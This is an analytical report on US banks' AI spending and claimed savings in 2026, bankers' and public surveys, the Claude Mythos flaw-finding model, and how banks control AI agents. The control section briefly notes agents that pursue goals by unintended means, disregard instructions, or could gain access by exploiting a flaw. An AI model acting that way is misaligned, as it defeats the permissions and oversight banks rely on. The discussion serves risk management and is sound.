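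The bank had approved more than 300 uses of AI by July. Of these, 114 were live uses of generative AI, and 34 of those were fully in place, so most of the programme had not yet fully reached the people it was meant to benefit.

The assistants find information and write first drafts. Relationship managers use them to prepare for client meetings, and investment bankers use them for research and presentations. An internal version of Erica sorts routine requests for consumer banking employees and leaves the exceptions to them. People still meet the clients and are responsible for the content of the presentations.

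Savings of this kind are the hardest to turn into money. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant saves each of 200,000 people ten minutes a day. That adds up to about 33,000 hours a day, or the work of some 4,200 full-time employees. But the bank cannot cut 4,200 jobs, because the saved time is spread across all 200,000 people, who may spend it on another client or a longer break. To lower costs, managers have to rearrange the work so that fewer people can do it, which is slow and unpopular.

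### Costs that rose while efficiency improved

Bank of America's finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, said AI had helped bring the bank-wide efficiency ratio down to 59% from 63% a year earlier (Estrada, 2026, *Bank of America’s AI bet is starting to pay off*). The ratio is expenses divided by revenue, so the bank was spending 59 cents for each dollar of revenue.

The bank's ratio of expenses to revenue fell from 63% to 59% because revenue grew faster than expenses. Second-quarter revenue rose 15% from a year earlier, from about $27.5 billion to $31.6 billion. Based on those ratios, expenses also rose, from about $17.3 billion to about $18.6 billion.

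About $2.5 billion of the extra revenue, or some 60%, came from trading and investment banking. Sales and trading revenue rose 33% to $7.2 billion, and investment banking fees rose by half to $2.1 billion. Moynihan gave "favorable capital markets conditions" as a reason. AI may have helped bankers prepare for some of the deals, and it may have kept expenses from rising even faster, but a bank with no AI would probably have had a good quarter too. Estrada also notes that Borthwick's measure doesn't specify how to separate AI's contribution from interest income and ordinary cost control.

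### What a thousand posts are worth

Job cuts look like firmer evidence, since a bank knows how many people it pays. In April Moynihan attributed the 1,000 jobs that Bank of America had shed through attrition (not replacing people who leave) to "eliminating work and applying technology", and he said repeatedly that the technology was AI.

1. The bank had about 210,000 employees, so 1,000 posts were just under 0.5% of the total.
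2. Assume that each post cost $200,000 a year in pay and benefits. This is probably generous, because routine jobs are the easiest to leave empty. It cannot be far too low, since all the bank's expenses, including buildings and computers, came to about $355,000 per employee at the yearly rate of the second quarter.
3. The saving is then $200 million a year, or $50 million a quarter.
4. The bank's profit for the first quarter was $8.6 billion, so the saving was worth about 0.6% of it. Even at $355,000 a post, it would have been only about 1%.

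Profit rose by $1.6 billion from the year before, and the $50 million saving is about 3% of that rise. The true share was smaller, because the saving is before tax and some of the people presumably left partway through the quarter. For comparison, the bank's traders bring in $50 million in less than half a day.

The cut saves $200 million, less than the roughly $350 million that Moynihan said the bank would spend on AI in 2026, according to CEOInterviews. If the $800 million benefit were a yearly sum and came from pay alone, the bank would have to do without 4,000 posts, assuming the same saving per post.

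Its executives have credited AI with the work of far more people than that. The 11,000 call-centre workers whose work they credit to Erica would cost $660 million a year, assuming $60,000 each. Two thousand programmers at $200,000 each would cost another $400 million, for a total of $1.06 billion. Moynihan's $800 million may leave out Erica, which is eight years old. If it doesn't, the bank must value AI's work at less than it would pay people to do it. It would be right to, because much of that work would not be worth doing at the cost of hiring people.

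### What Moynihan told staff and what he told investors

In April Moynihan predicted more such cuts in the months and years to come. Around the turn of the year he had said on television that his employees did not have to worry about AI, but within weeks he told investors on the January call that he expected headcount to fall in 2026, as The Stack reports. He seems to have held much the same view throughout and to have told the television audience only the reassuring part.

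Other banks made deeper job cuts. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Bank of America together shed 15,000 employees while their combined profits rose 18% to $47 billion. All six said AI had helped them cut jobs and automate work. Charlie Scharf, who runs Wells Fargo, has been franker than most about AI leading to fewer jobs. He said in December that most other bank chiefs were "afraid to say it".

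Executives can have reasons either to exaggerate or to play down AI's part in job cuts. Investors like to hear that a bank is ahead in technology, and crediting AI sounds better than admitting the bank had hired too many people. If a post disappears after someone leaves, outsiders cannot tell whether software took over the work, colleagues absorbed it, or it was never needed.

### PNC's AI factory and the price of tokens

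PNC's executives describe savings mainly as a way to fund investment. In July the finance chief, Robert Reilly, said PNC was on track to cut $350 million of costs in 2026 and that the programme would fund much of its investment in business and technology, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 PNC Financial Services Group Inc Earnings Call* (2026). The cut is about 2.5% of the $13.8 billion of expenses in PNC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). PNC still expected its total expenses to rise by about 8.5% in 2026, no doubt partly because it had taken over another bank, FirstBank. Reilly did not mention AI when he described the programme, so it would be wrong to call the $350 million an AI saving.

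PNC claims much more for automation. According to PYMNTS's *PNC Says Automation Added 30 Points of Operating Leverage Since 2022*, the bank is paying for record technology investment with savings from earlier automation and AI. Operating leverage is revenue growth minus expense growth. Between 2023 and 2025, PNC's revenue rose 7.5% and its expenses fell 1.3%, a gap of about 9 points from all causes, not just automation. The 30 points therefore probably refer to one part of the bank, or to a comparison with what PNC thinks it would have spent without automation. Such comparisons are legitimate, but nobody outside the bank can check them.

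The bank also wants to depend less on technology companies. In June its chief executive, Bill Demchak, said PNC was building more of its own AI infrastructure partly to protect itself from rising costs (Place, 2026, *Why PNC is building its own 'AI factory'*). A bank with its own infrastructure could, for example, run open-weight models, which anyone may download, on computers it owns or rents. It would then pay for the machines instead of for each request. The machines cost much the same whether they are busy or idle, so this is cheaper only if the bank keeps them busy.

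A factory of this kind would also reduce vendor risk, the risk a bank takes on by depending on an outside supplier. PNC would be harmed less if a lab raised its prices or delayed or withdrew a model. But PNC would have to find and fix more faults itself, and as a small customer it would have less influence over the labs.

Demchak's worry about cost was widely shared by the summer. *How banks are looking to tame their growing AI bills* (Place, 2026) reported that some banks were balking at a "sea change" in how technology companies charged for AI, and advised them to use tokens more sparingly. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so charging by the token means charging for use. An agent may need thousands of times as many tokens as a short question, because it reads files, tries things, checks the results and tries again.

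A bank that moves from assistants to agents can see its AI bill multiply even if no more employees use AI. Bank of America's 400,000 prompts a day come to about 100 million over a working year. With invented prices, the yearly bill would be $2 million if each prompt were a short question costing two cents, and $200 million if each set off a long agent task costing $2. The larger figure is half of what Moynihan said all the projects cost.

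By Maricic's count, AI costs came up on 53% of financial companies' earnings calls in the latest season, up from 3% in late 2022. He says firms can usually cut about 40% of their yearly AI spending, based on 40 engagements he has led. He sells advice on cutting these costs, so the 40% figure deserves some suspicion, but banks' complaints about their bills suggest that AI costs are a real problem.

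### Why savings are hard to prove

Maricic's team also searched 919 earnings calls held by 60 large financial firms since January 2023 for a dollar figure for what AI had saved or earned. They found only one, from the data company S&P Global, which reported about $9 million a year from a transcription tool. Analysts had asked for such a figure 29 times without getting it. Moynihan gave his figure at a conference rather than on an earnings call, so analysts do not compare it from quarter to quarter.

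JPMorgan Chase has been just as wary. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said at a conference in June 2025 that the bank had spent $2 billion on AI and got about $2 billion of benefits, which would mean it was breaking even. Four months later the bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told analysts that AI savings were "hard to prove". Bank of America claims two dollars back for every dollar spent, twice the return Dimon described, but its claim came a year later, when models were better, and the two banks may not count benefits in the same way.

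It is hard to measure what AI saves a bank because nobody can observe the same bank without it. A bank could get a better estimate by giving a tool to a random half of its teams and comparing them with the other half after six months. That would be awkward for a bank that wants everyone to use the tool at once, and it would still miss gains that come only after the whole organisation has changed how it works.

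Those later gains may be the largest. Maricic, who expects AI to benefit most organisations eventually, points to the productivity J-curve, in which a new general technology costs money at first, while firms learn new skills and rebuild their processes, and pays off years later. In a 1994 survey of 99 completed projects to redesign how companies worked, two-thirds had mediocre results or worse. By the end of the 1990s, information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in US productivity growth. If a bank has no savings to show in 2026, it is therefore hard to tell from its accounts whether it is wasting money or is still early in the process.

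AI gives a bank only a limited advantage over rivals that buy from the same labs, though Moynihan has called it a competitive moat. If every large bank can process a loan for less, competition will pass much of the saving to borrowers, and the labs may take some of the rest by raising prices. Maricic's example of a fading advantage is a group of Chinese investment funds that adopted AI early. In 2025 their returns were 20 percentage points higher than those of human stock pickers. By the following April their lead over the market index had halved, and in July they lost 17% on average. Funds are not very comparable to banks, however, because traders can copy a winning strategy in weeks.

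If competition does take away the advantage banks gain from AI, a bank needs AI just to keep up with its rivals, and giving it up would cost the bank far more than its profits from AI suggest.

### From July to October

Bank of America's AI spending plans grew through the year, and nothing in them suggests the September warnings slowed the bank. In an undated Forbes interview, CEO Brian Moynihan put spending on new AI deployments at about $250 million for the year, according to CEOInterviews' *Brian Moynihan on AI investment*. His later figures are higher.

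| When | AI spending | Projects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos | About $350 million for the year | About 100 implemented | CEOInterviews |
| July 2026 | – | More than 300 approved; 114 live uses of generative AI, 34 of them fully implemented | AllMind |
| 14 September 2026 | $400 million | 130 to 140 in place | Maricic |
| Reported 12 October 2026 | To double in 2027 | – | PYMNTS |

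The definitions change from one occasion to the next, so the growth is less exact than it looks. If Moynihan meant to double the $400 million, the bank would spend about $800 million on AI in 2027, or about 6% of a technology budget that has been running at $13 billion a year. Part of the increase may go toward higher prices, in which case the bank's use of AI will not double.

His tone became more confident too. In July he said that all the approved uses had "good economics". In September, six days after Coxon resigned, he claimed a return of two to one. The change probably came from having more projects running and from investors pressing for numbers. He might have said the same if nobody had resigned.

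PNC had less to revise. Demchak and Reilly did not mention AI in their prepared remarks in July. When an analyst asked whether spending on AI was behind PNC's strong loan growth, Demchak said the growth was "too broad-based to lay it all on AI". The bank's $350 million target covered 2026, which had three and a half months left when the warnings came, and did not depend on any particular model.

Some European banks have set longer-term targets. PYMNTS reported in October that Société Générale expected AI to deliver up to $669 million of the $2.1 billion it plans to save by 2029, nearly a third. Commerzbank expected about $557 million a year from 2030, just after the date in Coxon's warning. A bank that took him seriously might still make that plan, because missing the target would matter little if he were right.

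Bank of America's third-quarter results, reported on 14 October, are weak evidence of whether the warnings changed anything, because only the last three weeks of the quarter came after Coxon's resignation. Any AI savings in those results came mostly from projects started months earlier. If banks changed their minds, the change would appear first in their budgets for 2027. In July Reilly declined to give PNC's guidance for that year and said the bank would sharpen its outlook towards the end of 2026. Bank of America already plans to double its AI spending.

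## What surveys of bankers and the public show

The United States has more than 4,000 banks, and the remarks of the chief executives of Bank of America and PNC don't show what bankers elsewhere think. Surveys cover more banks. In 2026 bankers told pollsters they would use more AI, but far fewer reported large benefits from it. Pollsters don't seem to have asked bankers about extinction, or to have published any survey of them conducted since Coxon resigned.

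Seven surveys provide most of the evidence. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026) summarises one by the American Bankers Association (ABA), the industry's US trade group. American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* (2026) reports the publication's own survey of people in the industry. *Banking Industry Executive Perspectives on the Future of Human+AI* presents survey results from ProSight, a membership association for financial firms. Three surveys come from firms that advise banks: KPMG's *2026 Banking Technology Survey* (2026), BRG's *AI in Financial Institutions*, and an Accenture survey that Banking Dive reported. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran the seventh, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Some of its results appear in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times.

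| Who asked | When (2026) | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRG | January | 110 executives involved in AI work, 60 of them at banks | AI use in 2026 | 94% expected an increase, none a decrease |
| American Banker | March | 206 people at banks, credit unions and payments firms | Effects on jobs | 3% said AI had led to workforce reductions |
| ABA, in ABA Banking Journal | Published 30 March | Banks, number not stated, plus interviews with community bank leaders | Adopting AI or doing nothing | Most saw doing nothing as the greater risk |
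| KPMG, with Forbes Insights | May | 200 US bank executives | Investment in the year ahead | 73% called generative AI a top priority, up from 61% in 2025 |
| Accenture, in Banking Dive | April to June | 212 retail banking and 110 capital markets executives in 20 countries | Value from AI | 20% saw widespread, sustained value |
| UK regulators, in 凤凰网 | Closed 31 July | About 100 regulated firms | AI agents | 80% used them, 2% gave them much autonomy |
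| ProSight | Month not stated | Banks, number not stated | Adoption by size | All banks above $10 billion in assets, and 84% of smaller ones, used AI or planned to within a year |

### Why banks fear standing still

The ABA's result compares two dangers to the bank and doesn't measure enthusiasm for AI. Bankers told the association that a bank that avoided AI altogether would depend more on its vendors, lose in-house expertise and become less competitive. The first two fears are probably connected, because vendors are building AI into the software that banks run on, and a bank where nobody understands AI has to take the vendor's word for how it works.

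Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms using AI consider most important, according to 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms say they understand these systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances of safety. When the supplier is an AI lab, those assurances come from the kind of company whose staff issued the September warnings.

The ABA survey is poor evidence that most banks were racing to adopt frontier models, partly because "doing nothing" is an extreme alternative. The bankers who responded considered traditional AI, such as pattern recognition, fairly mature. They kept generative AI under tight control and had much less confidence in its near-term benefits, because they worried about data security, accuracy and regulation. They preferred tasks that support an employee's judgement, such as reviewing documents, to ones where AI deals with customers or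 makes decisions by itself. A bank with these views could reject "doing nothing" and still hardly be affected if the labs slowed down.

The British results are similar. Four in five firms had deployed AI agents, but fewer than one in ten expected to let them carry out trades within the next year.

### Wide use and patchy returns

ProSight's adoption figures combine banks that use AI with banks that only plan to, so the share using it in early 2026 was probably lower. In BRG's more specific figures, 54% of respondents said their organisation was actively using AI in most core functions, and another 42% said it was doing so in several.

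The lowest figure for results comes from American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO*, which cites an Accenture analysis of banks' AI maturity. The analysis classed only 8% of banks as "front-runners" seeing a strong return on their AI investments. The label is Accenture's own. Its *Front Runners Guide Scaling AI* (2025) describes which AI projects companies should bet on, drawing on the views of Accenture experts who had advised on 2,000 generative AI projects. The 8% probably rests on the same sort of grading. It is a consultancy's judgement of how advanced banks are, not the share of bankers who said they were pleased with their returns, and it does not mean that the other 92% are losing money.

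Accenture's newer figure of 20% is easier to interpret because the firm asked executives directly. About 64 of the 322 reported widespread, sustained value. The earlier 8% figure measures something different, so the rise from 8% to 20% can't be read as progress. Mike Abbott, who leads Accenture's banking work worldwide, told Banking Dive that making each person 10% or 15% more productive at particular tasks "does not add up to system-wide productivity". He thought most banks had not worked out how to reorganise the work around AI.

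BRG's respondents seem much more satisfied. Of those who had AI in customer service, 75% said it had fundamentally improved efficiency there. But only 54% of the sample had it in customer service, so about 40% of all respondents reported this improvement. BRG also chose people involved in their firms' AI work, and 70% of them had implemented AI themselves, so many may have been rating their own work. To judge returns, 45% used financial measures such as cost savings, while 15% used measures such as how often staff log in, which can be high even if a tool saves nothing.

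In another survey, of 694 people in banking, accounting, insurance and related fields, roughly half reported a positive return from AI on employee efficiency, according to American Banker's *Are banks getting what they pay for as the top AI spenders?*. Respondents seem more likely to report gains when the question is narrower. Half or more see a gain in one department or in employee efficiency, but only a fifth see one that is widespread and lasting.

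Weak returns had not slowed spending before September either. Abbott said that fear of missing out was driving the initial investment and that banks were not yet very worried about getting their money back, though he expected returns to "take center stage" in 2027. So most banks that carried on after the warnings were pursuing a profit they expected later and feared a competitor would get first, rather than protecting a large, proven one.

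### Jobs

Of the 206 people American Banker surveyed, 3%, or about six, said AI had led to workforce reductions. Another 28% said it was making their firm more efficient, 12% said it had added to what employees could do, and 4% reported a negative effect such as layoffs or lower morale. American Banker's *More than half of US bankers say AI is a priority* (2026) describes the respondents as people in "a variety of positions", some of them at payments firms or neobanks (banks without branches), although the newspaper's story calls them all bank executives.

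Their forecasts were gloomier. A third of respondents at large national banks, and 30% at midsize and regional banks, expected headcount to fall significantly within twelve months.

The 3% figure could be right even though six of the largest US banks shed 15,000 jobs, because few of the 206 respondents may have worked at those banks. Some who did may also have counted only layoffs, not attrition, as "workforce reductions".

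### The dangers on the questionnaires

BRG asked respondents where AI would most increase their organisation's exposure to risk over the next three years, and published results for nine areas. Fraud and financial crime came top with 49%. Credit risk and regulatory enforcement each got 42%, trading models 36%, unfair treatment of customers 33% and interruptions to business 32%. Dependence on vendors got 24%, reputation 18% and the workforce 14%.

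KPMG's respondents worried mostly about security. *Banking Leaders’ Prepare for Anticipated Disruption from AI and Cyber Investments Increase* (2026) lists the leading emerging threats as flaws that AI introduces into code (63%), deepfakes (62%), AI bots (57%) and the difficulty of securing AI agents (50%). It also reports that 84% of banks were spending more on cybersecurity because of AI. On a separate question about large banks' dependence on a few suppliers or skills, 69% named cloud companies and 53% named vendors. Only 24% named vendors in BRG's survey, probably because its respondents could choose fraud instead.

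Existential risk does not appear in any of these results. The closest item is the security of AI agents, which refers to a bank's own agents.

A banker who thought extinction was the greatest danger could not choose it from BRG's list, so its absence from the answers reflects BRG's questions more than bankers' views. The omission is reasonable, because BRG was asking about risks to each organisation that its managers could act on, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would not be a risk to one bank in particular. A consultancy also has a commercial reason to ask about fraud rather than extinction, since it can sell banks advice on fraud.

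The ABA's interviews are slightly better evidence, because interviewees can usually raise subjects that are not on the list. Bankers most often cited data readiness, governance, regulatory uncertainty and information security as challenges, so extinction was probably not a common worry among community bankers in early 2026. But the ABA reported only the most common answers, so a worry raised by only one or two bankers would not appear. It also conducted the interviews and reported the results more than five months before Coxon resigned.

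None of this can show what share of bankers think the danger is real, or whether the bankers who believe it is real also think a bank should act on it. A pollster could find out cheaply by surveying a few hundred bankers anonymously, using questions the American public has already answered.

### Who answered, and when

The British survey, which was voluntary, stayed open until 31 July, according to Whittaker (2026) in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. That was more than five weeks before Coxon's resignation, and none of the other six surveys with known dates is later. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) cites "an October survey" of 300 executives that asked whether banks can shut down misbehaving AI models. That survey was published in October, but its fieldwork took place in June and July, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency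 for Performance* (2026). By early December, no survey of bankers conducted after the warnings seems to have appeared. The existing surveys show how keen banks were on AI before the warnings, but they can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

People also choose whether to answer, and a bank with no interest in AI is likely to ignore a questionnaire about it. Suppose 60% of banks use AI and those banks are three times as likely to reply as the others. Then 82% of replies (1.8 / 2.2) will come from banks that use AI, and adoption will look much wider than it is. Both inputs are invented, but the bias could easily be this large.

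Respondents may also overrate themselves. In American Banker's *Bankers say they're AI fluent, but measurement is 'ad hoc'* (2026), 16% rated their organisation's AI literacy high or very high, but 24% gave that rating to their own department. Most of their banks had no way of measuring AI literacy.

Several sponsors sell services or products that their surveys could help promote. KPMG, BRG and Accenture advise banks, and bankers have two reasons to hire them after reading that nearly all their competitors are adopting AI but few get much out of it. Accenture also promotes the potential gains, and finews.asia's *Accenture* reports its estimate that banks can gain 30% in productivity if they scale up generative AI effectively. Other sponsors can benefit from findings that are unfavourable to AI. American Banker cites a survey by Lightrun, which sells debugging software, in which finance engineers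 spent 39% of their working week debugging and troubleshooting AI-generated code.

The finding that most firms use AI does not depend on these sponsors. UK regulators have also surveyed financial firms, as has the University of Cambridge, together with the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of firms were adopting AI. The claims about returns are not backed by similar surveys from outside these sponsors.

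### Whether the public has soured on AI

Place wrote that the public had soured on AI. The next day, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought it would do more good than harm.

Public opinion of AI did worsen, but before September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm than good in March, up 11 points from April 2025. The share then stayed roughly the same after the warnings, since a fall of two points is within the range of chance. The Pew Research Center's figures suggest the same timing. In June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*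 (2026). That is a ratio of more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021.

Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is an existential risk, which is fair as long as the risk may be small. The words "could potentially" cover even unlikely threats. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it, so the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned are not all predicting what Coxon predicted.

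When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. In this respect the public is closer to the bankers than the headline suggests, because the fraud and deepfakes that worry bankers also involve people misusing AI.

Other polls from those weeks agree that Americans want AI to develop more slowly.

- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.
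- In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own initiative. They too preferred slowing development to stopping it.

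The warnings may have made some people more afraid without changing what they expect from AI in daily life. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. Quinnipiac's flat trend deserves more weight because YouGov draws its samples from people who sign up to take surveys, a method that Roser excludes as prone to bias.

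These questions are about AI and the companies that develop it, and people can want the labs to slow down without minding that their bank uses Claude to sort its email. But a bank that uses AI conspicuously is offering customers something most of them expect to do more harm than good. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. BRG's consultants think financial firms underestimate the danger to their reputations, which only 18% of respondents had picked, and the public polls support that view.

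Disliking AI does not stop people from using it. According to the title of Quinnipiac's March poll, which Roser lists, Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. Many people who fear for human survival presumably still use chatbots, and they could defend doing so much as a bank could.

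## The AI dangers banks do guard against

Banks act on the security threats that bankers named in surveys. In the spring of 2026, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to fix software flaws that AI models could expose. No bank seems to have hired anyone because AI might cause human extinction.

### Claude Mythos and the time to fix a flaw

A flaw in a bank's software does no harm until someone finds it and works out how to exploit it. When the bank learns of a flaw, its programmers write a fix, called a patch, test it on a copy of the system and then install it. Testing takes time, but a bad patch can stop payments, just as an attack can. Banks could take weeks to patch minor flaws as long as attackers were also slow to find and exploit them.

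The version of Claude Mythos that Anthropic restricted in April threatened to make attackers much faster. Anthropic says Mythos can spot flaws that no human has noticed in 30 years, according to American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks*. During testing it completed 181 exploits without human help, 鲍 reports in *美银CEO加入担忧行列，警告Mythos正威胁金融系统安全*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Programs that scan software for flaws have existed for years, and American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* describes the change as an increase in speed.

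By May, banks were sometimes taking only days to patch flaws they might once have left for weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) cites unnamed people who said Mythos was finding hundreds or even thousands of low- to moderate-severity flaws and was expert at chaining them together.

Attackers who chain flaws together undermine the usual practice of ranking each flaw separately for repair. Suppose one flaw lets a stranger read a list of staff user names. Another lets anyone with a user name reset the password of a disused test account, which has mistakenly been given access to real customer records. Ranked separately, these flaws would all sit near the bottom of the repair queue, yet together they let a stranger read customer records. A bank facing attackers who can build such chains has to clear the whole queue quickly.

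JPMorgan Chase was a publicly named partner when Anthropic launched the restricted version. Reuters reports that Goldman Sachs, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, said in April that the bank was using a beta version, while a spokesperson said it was not in the group Anthropic had given access to. The bank may have got the model another way.

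Smaller banks lacked the money and computing power for Mythos, so large banks shared some of what they found. Anthropic charged $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote, five times the price of its best widely available model. Even so, a large bank probably spends less on finding flaws than on repairing them, because repairs take people. If a bank has 100 million lines of code, at ten tokens a line (both figures are invented), one reading costs $25,000 and a hundred readings cost $2.5 million, plus the charge for what the model writes.

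On 5 May Amodei said companies had six to twelve months to fix vulnerabilities in their software before Chinese models matched Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*. If he was right, Chinese models could match Mythos as early as November 2026. Patching is still worthwhile after attackers get such a model, but a bank no longer has a head start on them.

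### What Dimon, Pick and Moynihan said

Within days of the restricted release, the chief executives of five large banks met Anthropic's leaders, the Federal Reserve chair and the Treasury secretary at the White House. The bankers were in Washington for other reasons, and someone familiar with the meeting told American Banker that they had not rushed to get there.

They sounded calm on their earnings calls the following week. Jamie Dimon told analysts that JPMorgan Chase was testing Mythos and was "very cognizant of the risks of cyber", but that banks overall were "rather well-protected". Pick called AI "our friend". He also said that Morgan Stanley needed to "get our gloves up" if the model had raised the risk to the whole system, American Banker reported.

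Dimon grew less calm. By May he said AI was exposing companies to more cyberattacks before it could help protect them, according to Quartz (2026). In mid-July he likened opening Mythos to the general public to handing ballistic missiles to individuals. Labs decide what to release, so at least one bank chief was willing to comment publicly on their decisions when his own bank stood to suffer from them.

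Moynihan gave his Bloomberg Television interview on Mythos the next day, Thursday 16 July 2026, a date given by both *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* and 鲍. This was nearly eight weeks before Coxon resigned. He said Bank of America had more than 3,000 people working on cybersecurity and spent over $1 billion a year on it. The bank was testing its own systems with Mythos, sharing the results with other banks and making sure its suppliers did similar work.

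He had already spent money on the problem by then. In October he told CNBC that the bank had added the 1,000 contractors in the second quarter and still had them. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) quotes him as saying, "That risk is real risk." In *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, Kobie (2026) calls them temporary, though they had stayed at least three months.

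The cost of the patching is less certain. Moynihan told analysts that Bank of America had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter, but that sum also covered work on complying with money-laundering rules, and he did not say how much went to each. Slashdot's summary wrongly attributes the whole amount to the patching. Still, the bank had saved perhaps $50 million a quarter by cutting 1,000 jobs with the help of technology, and 1,000 contractors on the same pay would cancel that saving.

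Customers have had their service disrupted as well. In May, Reuters' sources predicted that banks might have to take systems offline more often. On 24 November, Betz (2026) reported in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that Moynihan attributed the recent glitches to patching against AI threats in real time and said customers' money was safe. Moynihan has a motive to blame security work rather than carelessness, but his explanation fits the sources' prediction.

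Anthropic warned banks about Mythos in April, and the banks acted within weeks. They could check the warning by running the model on their own code and looking at the flaws it found, and they stood to lose money if they ignored it. Nobody can check Coxon's warning that way, which helps explain the banks' behaviour but does not show whether Coxon is right.

### How a bank controls an AI system, with Citi's coding agents as an example

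Model risk management is the set of procedures by which a bank lists, tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. Because an AI agent takes actions, while a credit model only produces a score, the bank also has to limit what the agent can access and be able to stop it.

American Banker's *How Citi, Citizens, TD deploy AI agents without upsetting humans* reports that Citi has given its 40,000 developers coding agents built with Devin, a Cognition product. Nikhil Joshi, a technology chief at Citi, explained at a conference how the bank chooses the agents' tasks and checks their work. He did not discuss how Citi lists the agents or would shut them off, so only the general practice is clear on those points.

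A bank first adds the AI system to an inventory, recording the model and its version, the supplier, the purpose, and the person responsible for it. A coding agent such as Devin needs a separate entry for each use, because an agent that comments on code can do less damage than one that changes it. The bank records the version because a supplier can change the model without renaming the product, and the bank may learn little about the new model from tests of the old one.

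Banks test AI agents before using them, and some tasks are much easier to test than others. Joshi said Citi's agents do work that is deterministic and easy to test, such as reviewing code and upgrading middleware, the software that connects other programs. To test an upgrade, a programmer can run the same thousand payments through the old and new versions and compare the results. Citizens uses agents to sort and answer customers' complaints. A complaint has no single correct answer, so a tester has to read samples and use judgement.

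The bank then limits the agent's data and permissions. Citi's agents work from the bank's coding standards, but an agent that pursues its goal by means nobody intended, like the ones Amodei described, may disregard such instructions. Permissions limit what the agent can do even then. For example, a bank can let an agent edit a copy of the code but allow only people to put the result into live use. The agent could get around that limit only by finding a flaw that gave it more access, so patching also helps a bank control its own agents.

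Another safeguard is human approval. At Citi, a developer reviews an agent's finished work as they would a colleague's. The agents have carried out more than a million code reviews, or about 25 per developer, and people could plausibly check that many. Checking was harder at Citizens, which rewrote its mortgage system of millions of lines with AI and moved it to the cloud in six weeks. If the system has three million lines, that is 100,000 lines every working day. Nobody can read code that fast, so Citizens must have relied largely on tests.

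People also check a machine's work less carefully when it is usually right, a habit called automation bias. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of US banking professionals, 34% chose it as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements, ahead of bad incentives, lack of skills and staff using AI without permission. A bank can test its reviewers by occasionally slipping known errors into the work.

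Monitoring is meant to catch faults that appear only after approval. Fraud models, for example, become less accurate as criminals change their methods. Citizens used to have people review about 5% of call-centre transcripts, and it is piloting AI agents that check them all. If one call in a thousand goes wrong, 100,000 calls include about 100 bad ones, and a 5% sample would contain about five of them. Checking every call could catch far more, unless the agent misses the same faults as the system it checks.

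The last step is shutting the system off. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a consultant and former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, recommends doing this in stages. The bank slows the agent down, narrows what it can do, makes a human approve its actions, and then stops it. An abrupt stop can do damage if the system is processing payments and nothing is ready to take over.

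Meghji cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of what can happen without such controls. In August 2012, the firm accidentally reactivated an old test program, which made millions of mistaken trades and cost the firm $440 million in 45 minutes. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, says a bank must decide in advance who has the authority to stop a model and what should trigger that decision, and then rehearse stopping it.

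Citi could probably stop its coding agents without much disruption, since its developers could take back the work. But the code the agents had already changed would stay in the bank's systems. To undo a fault, Citi would need a record of the agents' changes.

### Erica and the right answer

Moynihan applies a stricter limit to Erica, Bank of America's assistant. In the interview covered by American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*, he talked about accuracy, whereas other bank chiefs talk mostly about efficiency. The bank had first tried putting Google search inside its app, but a customer who asked "What's my balance?" might get a picture of a scale or a yoga class.

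So the bank worked with researchers at Stanford to build its own model. Erica draws on 110 of the bank's systems and is designed to answer 700 types of question. An assistant of this kind identifies the type of question a customer is asking and fetches the answer from the bank's records. It can mistake one question for another, but it is much less able to make up a balance than a model that writes its replies freely.

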